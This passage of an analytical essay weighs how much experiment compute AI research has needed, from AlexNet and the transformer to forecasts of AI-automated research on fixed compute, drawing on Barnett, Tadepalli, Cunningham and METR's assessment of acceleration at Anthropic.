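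These budgets are small only by present standards. Eight H100s have about 2,500 times the peak speed of AlexNet's two cards. The experiments in the transformer paper used 85 times AlexNet's training compute, and ASCI Red would have needed more than a year to run them at the speed it reached in its 1996 test. Barnett's catalogue shows that many recent methods did not need the largest machines of their day, but it doesn't show that anyone could have developed them in the 1990s.

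The compute used to develop methods that needed training runs also grew, by about 2.5-fold a year, or a hundredfold over five years. Cheaper hardware accounts for less than a factor of four of that. Researchers may have used more compute because they had it or because the easier discoveries were gone, and the catalogue doesn't show which.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so his figures leave out the failed runs that Gwern considers essential. They also omit the earlier work that a method built on and later tests at larger scale. He therefore treats them as a lower limit on the compute researchers used. But they are not a lower limit on what the methods required, because researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner.

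Sutskever made a similar point in his interview with Patel. He said that AlexNet used two GPUs and that no experiment for the transformer used more than 64. This is consistent with Barnett's account, in which the transformer's inventors trained all their models on a machine with eight GPUs. Sutskever concluded that research needs some compute but not the largest amount anyone has. He has an interest in this view because he runs a company with $3 billion in funding and much richer competitors.

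Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once. He said people adopted it because it kept working at larger scales, and that a laboratory with fifty promising ideas needs compute to find out which is the next transformer. Sutskever agreed with this history but said a company can prove an idea without the largest possible machine.

Both are right about the transformer. It needed 61 times less compute than an earlier system to reach the same translation quality, so its inventors could see its value immediately. But nobody could see at that scale that its advantage over LSTMs would keep growing with compute.

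The first stage might even have been possible in the 1990s. A transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP does as well as an LSTM trained with about six times as much. At the rate of the Berkeley speech group's GFLOP-day jobs, a run would have reached 10^15 FLOP in twelve days, so a well-equipped laboratory could have noticed the difference if someone had thought of the design. The same run would have taken over a century on LeCun's workstation. Trials small enough for that machine would probably have given misleading results, as Karpathy's disappointing result with a small transformer suggests.

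### Research by AI systems on a fixed amount of compute

Forecasters face the same question about AI systems that do research. Suppose thousands of copies of a model propose and program experiments, but their developer gets no more chips. Progress could speed up a great deal if good methods come mainly from thinking, but if they come from large experiments, the copies will have to wait for computing time to run them.

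Barnett's figures show that the number of new methods a data centre could develop depends heavily on how large a useful experiment has to be. A data centre with 100,000 H100s running at a third of their peak speed would need little more than a second to perform as many operations as all the experiments in the transformer paper. Barnett's trend implies that a typical new method will take 10^24 FLOP to develop by 2028. The same data centre would have enough computing power for only about 1,000 such methods a year.

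Hanson had asked Moravec for a formula that would relate research output to researchers and machines, and economists now work with several. Tadepalli, in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), uses one by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes the work of AI systems. In this formula, more labour always helps. If labour and experiments can hardly replace each other, a better description might be:

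progress ∝ 2 / (1/labour + 1/experiment compute)

The table shows what happens when labour grows and compute stays at 1.

| Labour | Progress by the first formula | Progress by the second formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

The second formula is only an illustration, but it shows how a shortage of experiments could cap progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. Gwern describes a similar situation before 2012, in which clever people ran too few trials and made almost no progress.

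Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in compute or human labour. They measure each influence as the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms in two ways, and acceleration sustains itself if the two effects add up to more than 1:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of capability on the search) > 1

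The direct effect is usually well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. By their rough calculation, each one-point gain on an index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared, though it seems to be rising. They list a shortage of compute for experiments among several shortages that could weaken the effect of AI capability on the search for new methods.

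In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli separates two conditions for AI progress to accelerate by itself on fixed compute. AI systems must be able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each unit of compute must supply more and more automated research. For each condition, he estimates how many times the quantity doubles when total research effort doubles, and both numbers must be above 1. He estimates 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for automated research per unit of compute (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated by itself in 49% of his simulations.

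The model's estimate of 49% looks like an even chance, but it covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, because Tadepalli deliberately left out the compute that experiments need. If experiments are a separate bottleneck, as they seem to have been for methods that work only at scale, the chance is lower.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at the company for eleven weeks to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval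 of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models reduced the factor to 1.4.

METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

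Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much AI must be helping researchers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She reasons that algorithms must be improving about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, a threefold speed-up from labour alone requires nine times as much labour, since 9^0.5 = 3. Each discovery also makes the next one harder, so she puts the necessary boost at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

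Tadepalli replies to METR that the compute to check is the compute used for experiments, rather than for training. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, because otherwise they can't find out which of their ideas work. By his formula, if labour and experiment compute grow by the same factor, compute produces 45% of the gain. By his full calculation, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, compared with 80% in METR's estimate. If Anthropic expanded its experiments, its faster progress is weak evidence about what AI researchers could achieve with fixed compute.
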